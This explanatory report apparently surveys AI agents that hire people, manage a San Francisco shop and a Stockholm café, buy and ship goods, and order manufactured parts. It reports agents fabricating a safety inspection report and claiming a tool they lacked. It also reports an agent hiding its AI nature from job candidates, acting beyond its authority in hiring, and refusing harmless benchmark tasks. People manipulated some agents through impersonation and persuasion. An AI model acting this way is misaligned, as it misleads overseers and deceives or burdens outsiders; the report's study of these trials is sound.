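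Some jobs did go smoothly. Besides the sign in Budapest, Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it, though the listing gave no reason for the task. Both tasks were short and public, and neither required a key, a delivery or anyone else's cooperation. By contrast, Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 parcel pickup at the launch attracted 30 applicants but remained undone.

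Customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings (52%) in the May sample. YeckehZaare doesn't count these as failed jobs, because the public data doesn't show whether anyone did the work or got paid. Nobody outside the company has measured how often a customer who picks an applicant and pays promptly gets the job done, and an agent would need that rate to plan anything larger. Workers were plentiful, so listings from an agent that answered its applicants might do much better than average.

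### What workers have to prove

YeckehZaare examined what customers asked workers to do and to send back as proof. Two people independently read each listing and recorded 13 kinds of requirement, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives the most common requirements as a share of the 779 listings.

| Requirement | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
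| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Link | 29.7% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's own account | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | 20.3% |
| Repeated checks over time | 19.4% |

YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 by how much it asked workers to reveal or do, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. Workers can't tell this from the pay offered. They often had to identify themselves to a customer who might be a program using an invented name. But the figures don't isolate the burden of proving the work was done, because a requirement could also be the job itself, as when someone hired to photograph a shopfront has to send a photo.

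Listings labelled agent or bot required physical action more often than those labelled human (75.0% against 44.7%), and also required photos more often (56.9% against 35.1%). Agents' lack of bodies and eyes could explain this, but YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data. Fieldwork for research made up 41.7% of the agent listings and only 7.8% of the human ones, so the difference may lie in the type of job rather than the type of customer. The result for repeated checks was especially fragile. Agent listings seemed to require them more than twice as often as human ones, but only about half as often once the listings under a single displayed name were removed.

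### Screening the listings

A site that invites automated customers can't prevent abuse by blocking bots. A listing posted with a valid API key passes ordinary bot detection whatever it asks for, so a person or a program has to read it. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was reviewing listings this way in February, and some openly fraudulent ones stayed up for their full run.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted about 35 abusive listings, 12% of the total, into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, authentication bypass, and referral fraud. Reconnaissance is the largest class, with twelve listings, but seven of these came from one automated system that paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. A company that maintains online maps could place the same order. Mehta and Deshkumar include such calls because the same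 method could gather information for a harmful purpose that the worker would never see. The marketplace does make that possible, but including the calls inflates the count of actual abuse.

Human customers were also posting this kind of work long before agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies that classed about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com as abusive, and some of the plainest fraud on RentAHuman came through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people misusing the platform, but only suggestive evidence of agents doing so against their principals' wishes. They worry that a program can now recruit strangers in bulk without a human recruiter.

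Simple screening would have caught much of this abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts, attempts to move contact or payment off the platform, and large numbers of positions at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of these was harmless. The other 51 are more than the roughly 35 listings in the six classes, so the paper evidently counts abuse in two ways.

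The low error rate also makes the rules look better than they are, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the listings, tested them on those same listings, and did not count obvious spam and test posts as errors. They describe the rules as a minimum that would stop crude abuse but not a careful poster.

They recommend that a person approve riskier listings before workers see them, and that the platform show workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman already has this information, which in February would have been more informative to workers than a label that read "human" for all 99 programmatic listings.

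## Running shops and cafés through hired staff

Vadim did a single job for Bengt, assembling a gym, but a shop needs people who come back every day. An agent that runs one therefore also has to plan shifts, keep its promises to staff and remember what it ordered last week. Andon Labs has tested agents on such work since 2025, starting with vending machines, some of them in a joint project with Anthropic. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm, each with an agent as manager.

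### How a model manages a shop

A language model only produces text, so Andon Labs connects it to software that turns the text into actions. Each cycle starts with an event, such as a message from a barista, an e-mail from a supplier or a timer that the agent set earlier. The software gives the model its standing instructions, the latest messages and some of its notes. The model then outputs a tool call, for example an e-mail ordering forty buns for Thursday. The software sends the e-mail, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model has nothing left to do.

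The San Francisco agent uses e-mail, a phone line, a company card and the shop's security cameras, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). It also exchanges messages with the staff, who open the door, fill the shelves and report what has run out.

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A shop's history soon outgrows the window, so the agent keeps notes on things like its bank balance. An old order affects the next one only if it is still in the window or the agent finds it in the notes. The agent may miss it because it never wrote the order down or because nothing in the current conversation prompts a search.

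### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge, a few baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, chat with customers and change prices. It could also hire Andon Labs staff by the hour to restock the fridge. Its e-mails went only to Andon Labs, which replied as the wholesaler without telling the model.

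The agent found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since nearly all the customers were employees, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

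It also acted as if it were human. After inventing a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what triggered this. The company attributed much of the agent's poor business sense to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it give in to requests, and expected better tools and newer models to help.

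By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent declared a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that filling the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

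Invented reports are more worrying than bad prices for a business with a physical site. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, an agent running on a small OpenAI model made one up, with a date and a finding of no fire hazards. Anyone who relied on the agent for information about the premises would have had no reason to send an inspector.

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. The agent also gained a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

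Anthropic also gave the agent a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Both agents ran on the same model and had similar weaknesses. Anthropic got more benefit from a simple procedure that required the agent to research an item's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer.

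It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and customers had grown tired of haggling. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the system, reporters talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

The agent tried to hire somebody only once in this phase. After an Anthropic employee reported shoplifting, it tried to recruit that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

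### The shop in San Francisco

When Andon Labs announced its next trial, it wrote that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna chose the branding, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games.

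Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, found the job through an advert that Luna placed on Indeed, NBC News reports. The agent initially hired two full-time workers. In the first two weeks it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Scheduling errors matter more in a shop than in a vending business because the agent can't unlock the door if nobody is on the morning shift.

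Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. According to Time figures cited in LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), by August the shop had made sales but no profit, and $61,186 of the original money was left. The loss includes setup costs, so it overstates the usual monthly loss. But business was not picking up. A reporter who visited for SFGate found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

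The agent has since moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2 December 2026) shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has been losing money faster since August than before.

### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, initially ran on Google's Gemini. It had about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the details itself. It dealt with the permits, arranged electricity and internet, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

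The agent's job advert said in its first line that an AI was hiring. Nextgov reports that about 30 people applied, some with PhDs, but the agent was looking for someone who could make coffee. It interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that he first took the advert for a joke because it appeared on 1 April. He got the job after a 30-minute conversation with a synthetic voice. He is happy with the pay but less happy about his right to disconnect from work, which is hard to protect because his AI manager operates at all hours.

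The agent was much worse at daily operations. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a few employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects the cause is the agent's limited context window, because the agent completely forgets an order once it drops out of the window.

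That explains repeat orders, but not every strange delivery. According to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison quotes, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. A perfect record of past orders would not have prevented either mistake. The agent had no first-hand experience of the kitchen and didn't ask the staff who worked there. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

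The agent made other mistakes by arranging only part of an event. It booked a party of 150 people but did not tell the staff. It scheduled a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. In both cases the agent did the digital part correctly, but someone in the building had to supply the missing step or discover the problem too late.

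Grzelczak noticed the later switch to GPT-5.5. The earlier version had been relaxed, while the new one sent questions about how many boxes of everything were left and why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The agent still responded to objections. It had refused to buy a proper sandwich fridge and bought a cheaper cold plate, but it agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after Grzelczak told it that they went bad. There were no cinnamon buns on the day of Nextgov's visit because the agent hadn't ordered any.

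The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but by May less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon Labs hoped that most of the spending was a one-off cost of opening. In June a screen on the café's wall showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000. That starting sum is about $28,000, more than the budget reported in May, but by either figure most of the money was gone within three months.

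Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. Even at 100 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in only 1,000 kronor, which would hardly pay one barista for a full day. The café had so little money left in June that it can't have covered its losses since then, so Andon Labs presumably did.

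### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Luna had decided to fire an employee of the San Francisco shop. Andon Labs called it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a person. According to the conversation records, people played a larger part in the decision than that description suggests.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals, TechFeed reports. It gave some warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook, much as the café's agent lost track of its orders.

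An Andon Labs employee eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. It changed this to dismissal after the Andon Labs employee told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Luna advised telling the worker in a conversation, so a person had to deliver the news. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

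A person therefore chose when to raise the matter and which employee to discuss, and asked a leading question. People also had the final say. Andon Labs says it overrules the agent only to prevent illegal or unethical decisions, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. In this case, however, it stepped in because the agent wasn't making a decision.

Andon Labs later replayed the case with other models. The most advanced models reached the same verdict, and weaker ones hesitated more. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one model. But if the replays included the same prompting, they can't show whether any of the models would have acted without it.

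Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. He doesn't expect this leniency to last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals, and he fears that more ruthless models could make bad employers. One of the shop's workers told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Other workers quoted by Ynetnews found working for an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

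### Whose business is it?

Some critics see these trials as little more than publicity. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (2026) describes Andon Market as a marketing tool for the company behind it, with no other clear purpose. Readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions were made by the agent and which by people.

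The agent, Luna, published a reply titled *On Running a Real Business*. Luna says it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without a human, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. It writes, "If this store fails, it's my failure", and argues that the real test is whether it takes responsibility for the outcome.

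That argument doesn't work, because Andon Labs would lose the money and still owe the rent. An agent's description of its own work isn't very reliable either. Another of the company's agents, running on GPT-5, described in detail a tool it didn't have for filling Amazon shopping carts, and still claimed to have it when staff questioned it.

Petersson told Fortune that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", but the founders approve Andon Market's significant purchases. They also opened its bank and e-mail accounts and told the agent to begin by hiring someone to run daily operations. The table compares what people contributed to each kind of business.

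| | Office vending machines | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Host company's office | Andon Labs' three-year lease | Andon Labs' lease |
| Physical work | Andon Labs staff, for an hourly fee | Shop staff, formally Andon Labs employees | Baristas, formally Andon Labs employees |
| Control of spending | A person completes each purchase | Founders approve significant purchases | Agent orders from wholesalers |
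| Help when things go wrong | Staff correct prices, handle refunds and stop bad orders | Staff repair tools and remind the agent of its rules | An Andon Labs employee nearby looks after the till and technical problems |

In all three cases Andon Labs or its partners also provided the starting money and carried the legal responsibility, so these businesses depend on human backers and aren't autonomous in that sense. The manager of a chain store doesn't sign the lease or employ the staff in their own name either, and may need approval for a large purchase. After the first vending machine, Anthropic similarly considered AI middle managers plausible despite the losses, since an agent only has to match human performance at a lower cost in some jobs.

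By that standard, the agents' record as managers is mixed. They recruited people who showed up and followed their instructions for months, so an agent with a willing principal can get physical work done every day without a body. But a chain would probably replace a manager who had to be reminded of the staff rules, bought eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and had lost most of the starting money by the summer.

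In late 2026 Andon Labs tested whether agents could run online businesses, rather than shops, without human help. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to accept payments from the beginning. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent so little. Few human founders would have made a profit within 77 hours either. But Andon Labs still has no business in which an agent reliably covers its costs, and an agent that can't do so needs someone else to keep paying the staff.

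### People who never agreed to take part

The first vending machine's customers were Anthropic employees who knew about the experiment and enjoyed trying to trick the agent. The café's suppliers had not chosen to take part in an experiment, but when Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent them several e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel it.

Willison objects to the café on ethical grounds because of this lack of consent. He compares it to the time agents in the AI Village infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you e-mails. Pike could delete the e-mails, whereas a supplier has to find and correct the order, and an official has to assess the application.

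An agent's mistakes are easier to excuse when they affect a bakery with a regular order than when they affect officials. Suppliers earn money from the café and can drop a customer who causes too much trouble, but officials can't refuse to deal with an applicant because the applications are bad. Human café owners also order the wrong things and send poor drawings to the police, but each mistake takes up their own time, whereas an agent can send a tenth e-mail as easily as the first.

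Job applicants are outsiders as well. Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Those candidates agreed to interviews without knowing that their prospective manager was an AI. Mona's advert, which mentioned the AI in its first line, still attracted about 30 people.

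According to Hanna Petersson, Andon Labs runs the café to find the ethical problems before AI employers become common. That is a reason to run such trials, but it doesn't justify burdening suppliers and officials without asking them first.

Andon Labs has previously used the kind of human approval that Willison recommends. In 2025 a reviewer stopped one of its vending agents from e-mailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a million dollars. When someone impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, the order failed because a person had to complete the purchase. Requiring approval for every message would make the café a poorer test of what an agent can do alone, but a person could check applications to authorities and urgent changes to orders, and let the agent handle routine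 conversations with the barista.

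## Buying, storing and shipping goods

An agent that needs an object rather than a worker can use online shops and parcel firms, which already serve customers they never meet. The agent that ran the Stockholm café had no trouble getting 6,000 napkins delivered that nobody needed.

### One order from search to doorstep

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google launched in January 2026, specifies what an agent and a shop send each other during a purchase. Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* works through an order in which one person buys $100 running shoes and a $25 T-shirt and another person receives them.

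The agent first searches the shop's catalogue for products, prices and delivery options. It starts the checkout by sending the product numbers, the quantities, and the recipient's city, state and ZIP code. The shop replies with its fees, an estimated tax and two shipping options, $5 for ground and $15 for express. The total with ground shipping is $145.99. When the delivery address changes to another city, the shop recalculates shipping and tax, and the total rises to $147.69. An agent with a spending limit of $146 would then have to stop or ask its principal.

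Next the agent sends the buyer's name, e-mail address and phone number, and the recipient's name and full address. It then sends a payment token, the billing address and data for fraud checks, such as the buyer's network address. The shop charges the card and returns an order number. In Google's own version, a person clicks "Buy now" and later the payment button, so the person makes the decision to buy while the software handles the forms.

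Nobody has touched the goods until now. A warehouse worker takes the shoes and the shirt off the shelf, packs them and labels the parcel. A driver collects it, staff and machines at a sorting centre send it to the right depot, and a second driver delivers it to the door. They all work from the label, which doesn't show whether a person or a program placed the order.

Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires shops to report when they confirm, ship and deliver an order, and to supply a tracking number and link when they ship it. UCP's *Order Capability* also lists problems such as a failed delivery attempt or a return to the sender. It has no field for a photograph, so the agent has to follow the tracking link and look for the driver's picture on the carrier's page. That picture can show a parcel on a doorstep, but not whether the item inside is the right size or whether the recipient,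 rather than someone else, picked it up.

### Goods the seller never handles

An agent can also sell goods without handling them. In drop-shipping, a shop takes the customer's order and payment and forwards the order to a supplier, who ships straight to the customer. The shop holds no stock and earns the difference between what the customer pays and what the supplier charges. A program can do nearly all of the shop's work, since forwarding an order means sending a product number and an address.

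The shop is vulnerable because it doesn't control the goods it sells. A supplier's stock list may be a day old, so the shop may learn that an item has sold out only after the customer has paid. The shop is still responsible for the order. In the United States, a federal rule requires sellers to ship within the time they promised, or within 30 days if they promised none. If they can't, they must get the customer's consent to a delay or refund the money.

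A third-party warehouse gives the seller more control. The agent buys 500 mugs and has the manufacturer send them to a warehouse firm, which counts and stores them, and charges for shelf space and for each order it packs. When a customer buys a mug, the agent's software sends the warehouse the delivery address. Amazon sells this service to merchants, even for orders placed on other websites. Nobody on the seller's side holds the mugs, so the agent will probably learn about defects such as loose handles from customer complaints.

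Parcel carriers offer APIs for the last part of the journey. The agent sends two addresses and the parcel's weight and dimensions, and gets back prices and delivery times. When it buys a label, it receives an image file and a tracking number. Somebody then has to pack the object, print the label and hand over the parcel. Some carriers will print the label at a counter, but if the object is in a locked office, the agent still needs someone with a key.

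Same-day services such as Uber Direct and DoorDash Drive work similarly for businesses with an account. The agent requests a quote, books the delivery, and can then track the courier. It can ask for proof of delivery, such as a photograph, a signature or a code that the recipient reads out. It can also specify in advance whether the courier should leave the parcel or take it back if nobody answers. The platform finds a courier who will take the job, often a gig worker, so the agent doesn't have to.

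### Standards for agents that buy

UCP had rivals from the start. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. Microsoft followed with Copilot Checkout three days before Google launched UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart.

*Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026) lists two later releases of UCP, which added catalogues, shopping carts and local delivery, and describes extensions to food ordering and hotels. It also names Amazon among the companies behind the standard, although *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents from its own store. Google states that checkout through UCP on its own services is open only to selected merchants and to products sold in the United States, Canada and Australia.

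A shop that supports UCP can still return a link and require the human buyer to finish the purchase on the shop's website. UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives the examples of a delivery that the buyer has to schedule and a high-value order that needs a review. Agents can't always predict when a shop will require this. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer describes checkouts that couldn't be completed by API, and could find nothing in the merchants' published profiles that showed which shops allow it.

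The card networks' schemes cover the payment rather than the shopping. According to Birch, Mastercard says that only registered agents can pay through its Agent Pay scheme, and they use tokens instead of card numbers. Mastercard also says that all its card issuers in Europe are ready for this. Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026 with more than 30 issuers and merchants.

An agent can also buy from a shop without the shop's cooperation. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, pays through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe that more than a million businesses accept. At other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase, and Muse enters it on the ordinary payment page. The buyer approves the total each time. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may skip this approval, according to its *Giving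 agents the ability to pay*.

### How much agents buy

Because of Muse, agents now make most of their purchases on shops' ordinary pages, which are designed for people. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-detection company Forter, counts purchases that agents completed at shops whose orders Forter screens. In the week of 7 September, 15% of these purchases went through the ordinary pages and the rest through protocols such as ACP and UCP, which were meant to open shops to agents. By the week of 23 November, the ordinary pages' share had risen to 80%. Muse alone placed 53% of the orders, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%.

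Purchasing by agents has grown fast from a very low base. From 26 to 30 November, agents' orders on Forter's network were at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. According to Birch, Meta said in its third-quarter earnings call that Muse purchases averaged over $200 and that shopping was the most common use. Forter's count includes travel and digital goods, so not every order involved shipping a physical product.

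The sums are small in absolute terms. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier, and roughly 92,000 orders at Forter's average price. Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old and that its users seemed to be coming back.

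Muse's users approve every total, so these figures don't show that agents buy things on their own initiative. Many people don't want more automation than that. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

Agents have also made many mistakes in tests. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on live websites, including purchases and bookings, and blocked only the final request so that nothing was ordered. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Some runs failed because a site's bot defences stopped the agent, and others because the agent refused a harmless task or stopped just before the last click. These results are from April, and today's leading models are much stronger. In *Evaluating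 Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight agents built on freely downloadable models filled the cart with exactly the right items in 30–57% of trials. One agent did too little and ran out of its allotted turns more often than the others, while another added items nobody had asked for, which is a worse mistake when the items are actually delivered.

Shops cause some of the difficulty. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 online stores with software that identified itself as automated. The software could work out the full price from the published terms at only 18 of them. An agent can usually get a total by starting a checkout and supplying an address, but to compare twenty shops it would have to start twenty checkouts.

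### What the checks look at

Several checks stand between an order and a delivery, and few of them concern the customer's humanity.

| Check | Concerns | What it establishes | Would it notice software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account verification | Payer | The customer controls an e-mail address or phone number, or the business exists | Sometimes, at sign-up |
| Card checks | Payer | The card is valid and, in some cases, its holder approves | No |
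| Fraud scoring | Payer | How closely the order resembles earlier fraud | Quite likely |
| Prohibited-goods rules | Goods | The law, the shop and the carrier allow the item | No |
| Age check at the door | Recipient | The person taking the parcel is old enough | No |
| Customs declaration | Goods | What they are, what they are worth and where they come from | No |
| Importer of record | Payer or recipient | Who owes the duty and answers for the declaration | No, but it can't be software |

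Fraud scoring is the check most likely to detect an agent. The software compares an order with earlier ones, using clues such as the network address, the device, the customer's history and the distance between the billing and delivery addresses. An honest agent can look suspicious because it runs in a data centre, has no history with the shop and fills in a form within seconds, so the shop may cancel a legitimate order. Forter advises shops to judge the identity and intent behind an order instead of blocking all automated browsers. Forter sells such assessments, but the advice makes sense for a shop that wants the sale.

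Rules about goods apply to people and agents alike, so they still work when an agent passes for a human shopper. In the EU, sellers may supply certain ingredients of explosives only to professional users or licence holders, and must report suspicious orders within 24 hours. Carriers require senders to declare hazardous contents such as loose lithium batteries, and air freight also goes through security screening. These checks rely on the sender describing the contents correctly, and an agent that has never seen the box may make an honest mistake. Its principal would still have to answer for the declaration.

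Age checks on deliveries apply to the person who receives the goods. In the United States, UPS and FedEx accept alcohol only from licensed businesses that have signed an agreement with them, and an adult of at least 21 must sign for the delivery. The driver checks that person's age and has no reason to ask who chose the alcohol. An agent can therefore order wine for a dinner party without difficulty, but if nobody is there to sign for it, the driver will take it away.

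Goods that cross a customs border need a declaration with a description, a tariff code, a value and a country of origin. An agent can draft one, and the parcel carrier often files it. The importer of record is the person or company legally responsible for the declaration and the duty. This is usually the recipient, unless the seller takes on the role. The recipient may get a text message from the carrier demanding payment. The parcel waits in a depot until someone pays, and the agent that placed the order may not know about the message.

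Customs duty now affects cheap purchases too. The United States suspended its duty exemption for parcels worth up to $800 in August 2025. Later that year, the EU agreed to charge a flat €3 on each type of item in parcels worth less than €150, starting in July 2026. Larger commercial shipments usually go through a customs broker, who in the United States needs a power of attorney from the importer. A company can grant one, but a person with authority has to sign it.

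### When a parcel goes wrong

Delivery usually needs no physical action from the buyer, but returns depend on the recipient. If the running shoes arrive in the wrong size, the agent can request a return and receive a label within a minute, and UCP can record the refund. But the recipient has to notice the mistake, tell the agent, repack the shoes and take them to a drop-off point. If the recipient doesn't do this, the money is lost.

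Damage is harder to handle because the shop's record shows an order as delivered even if the item arrived broken. Shops and carriers set deadlines for claims and typically want photographs of the item and its packaging, but someone may have thrown the packaging away by the time the agent asks for photographs.

A delivery can also fail when the address is valid. Software can check that a street and number exist, but not whether the recipient has changed offices or the building has two entrances. If the driver can't find the recipient, they may phone, try again the next day or leave the parcel at a pickup point, where the staff may ask for identification. An agent that monitors the tracking data can spot a failed attempt quickly and send a correction, but it can't meet the driver in person.

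Opening the door is not enough for some deliveries. Frozen food has to go into a freezer within the hour. Drivers often bring a machine on a pallet only as far as the kerb, and they expect someone to be there to sign for it and move it inside with a pallet truck, through a doorway that is wide enough.

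## Ordering manufactured parts

An agent that needs a part online shops don't sell, such as a bracket of an unusual length or a circuit board for a new sensor, can send a design file to an on-demand manufacturer. These companies make parts to order, often as few as one. They follow the file, so a mistake in the design ends up in the part.

### From file to part

The customer uploads a computer-aided design (CAD) file, then picks a material and any extra work, such as bending or painting. Within seconds, the manufacturer's software returns a price and a delivery time. It also checks whether the machines can make the part, using criteria that depend on the manufacturing process.

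| | Circuit board | Machined metal part | 3D-printed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Etching copper, drilling, soldering components | Cutting material away from a block | Building up thin layers |
| Main file | Copper and hole patterns for each layer | 3D model, plus a drawing for tight tolerances | 3D model |
| Typical fault the software finds | Copper tracks too close together | Inside corners too sharp for a round cutter | Walls too thin to print |

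Xometry passes orders to a network of independent workshops, while SendCutSend cuts sheet metal in its own factories. At both companies, staff also review part files after the customer orders, and contact the customer if the shape won't work, according to *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026). An agent may therefore pay for a part before learning that it can't be made as designed.

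For a sheet-metal bracket, the manufacturer next arranges the part on a large sheet with other customers' parts. A laser cuts it out, a press bends it, and someone may remove the sharp edges. The manufacturer inspects the part before shipping it, usually by comparing it with the file. This comparison can't reveal a measurement error in the file, such as holes specified 40 mm apart when the holes in the customer's wall are 45 mm apart.

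Manufacturers and software companies have begun to open this process to agents. In May 2026 Autodesk released MCP support for its CAD program Fusion, so an outside agent can work directly on an open design. Xometry's technical documentation now includes an index written for AI agents. Fractory, which also sells custom manufacturing, is building an MCP server but so far offers only a waiting list.

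### A small sensor board

Suppose the office manager wants five small circuit boards that measure the temperature in the meeting rooms. The agent first needs a schematic, which shows how the components connect, and then a layout, which specifies where the components and copper tracks go.

*How to Design a PCB with Flux.ai*, a guide by the Chinese board maker JLCPCB, goes through a similar job, a 15 by 15 mm USB hub. The AI agent in the design program Flux.ai plans the circuit, picks the components and places them on the board. The user then adjusts the placement, draws the copper connections and exports the files for the order. Gerber files describe the copper and the holes, a parts list names the components, and a placement file gives their positions.

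Board makers commonly charge a few dollars for five bare boards of this size. With components, soldering and shipping, the total is more likely to be $50 to $200. Production usually takes a few days and ordinary international delivery about another week. Each revision is a new order with the same wait, and board designers often expect to need a second version.

### How good the designs are

Language models can now produce valid CAD files most of the time, but the part in the file is often wrong. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,745 industrial parts to reproduce from text, an engineering drawing, a photograph or a computer-generated image. Each model wrote a program that built the part in FreeCAD, which is free CAD software. GPT-5.5 produced a valid object most often, 93% of the time.

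Li and colleagues then divided the volume that the model's part shared with the correct one by the total volume the two filled together. A perfect copy scores 1, and a flat bracket with the right outline but twice the right thickness scores about 0.5. GPT-5.5's valid parts averaged 0.38. Kimi K3 had the highest average, 0.45, but produced a valid object only about a third of the time. The models often left out fine details, and a bracket without its mounting holes is useless even if nearly all of its volume is correct.

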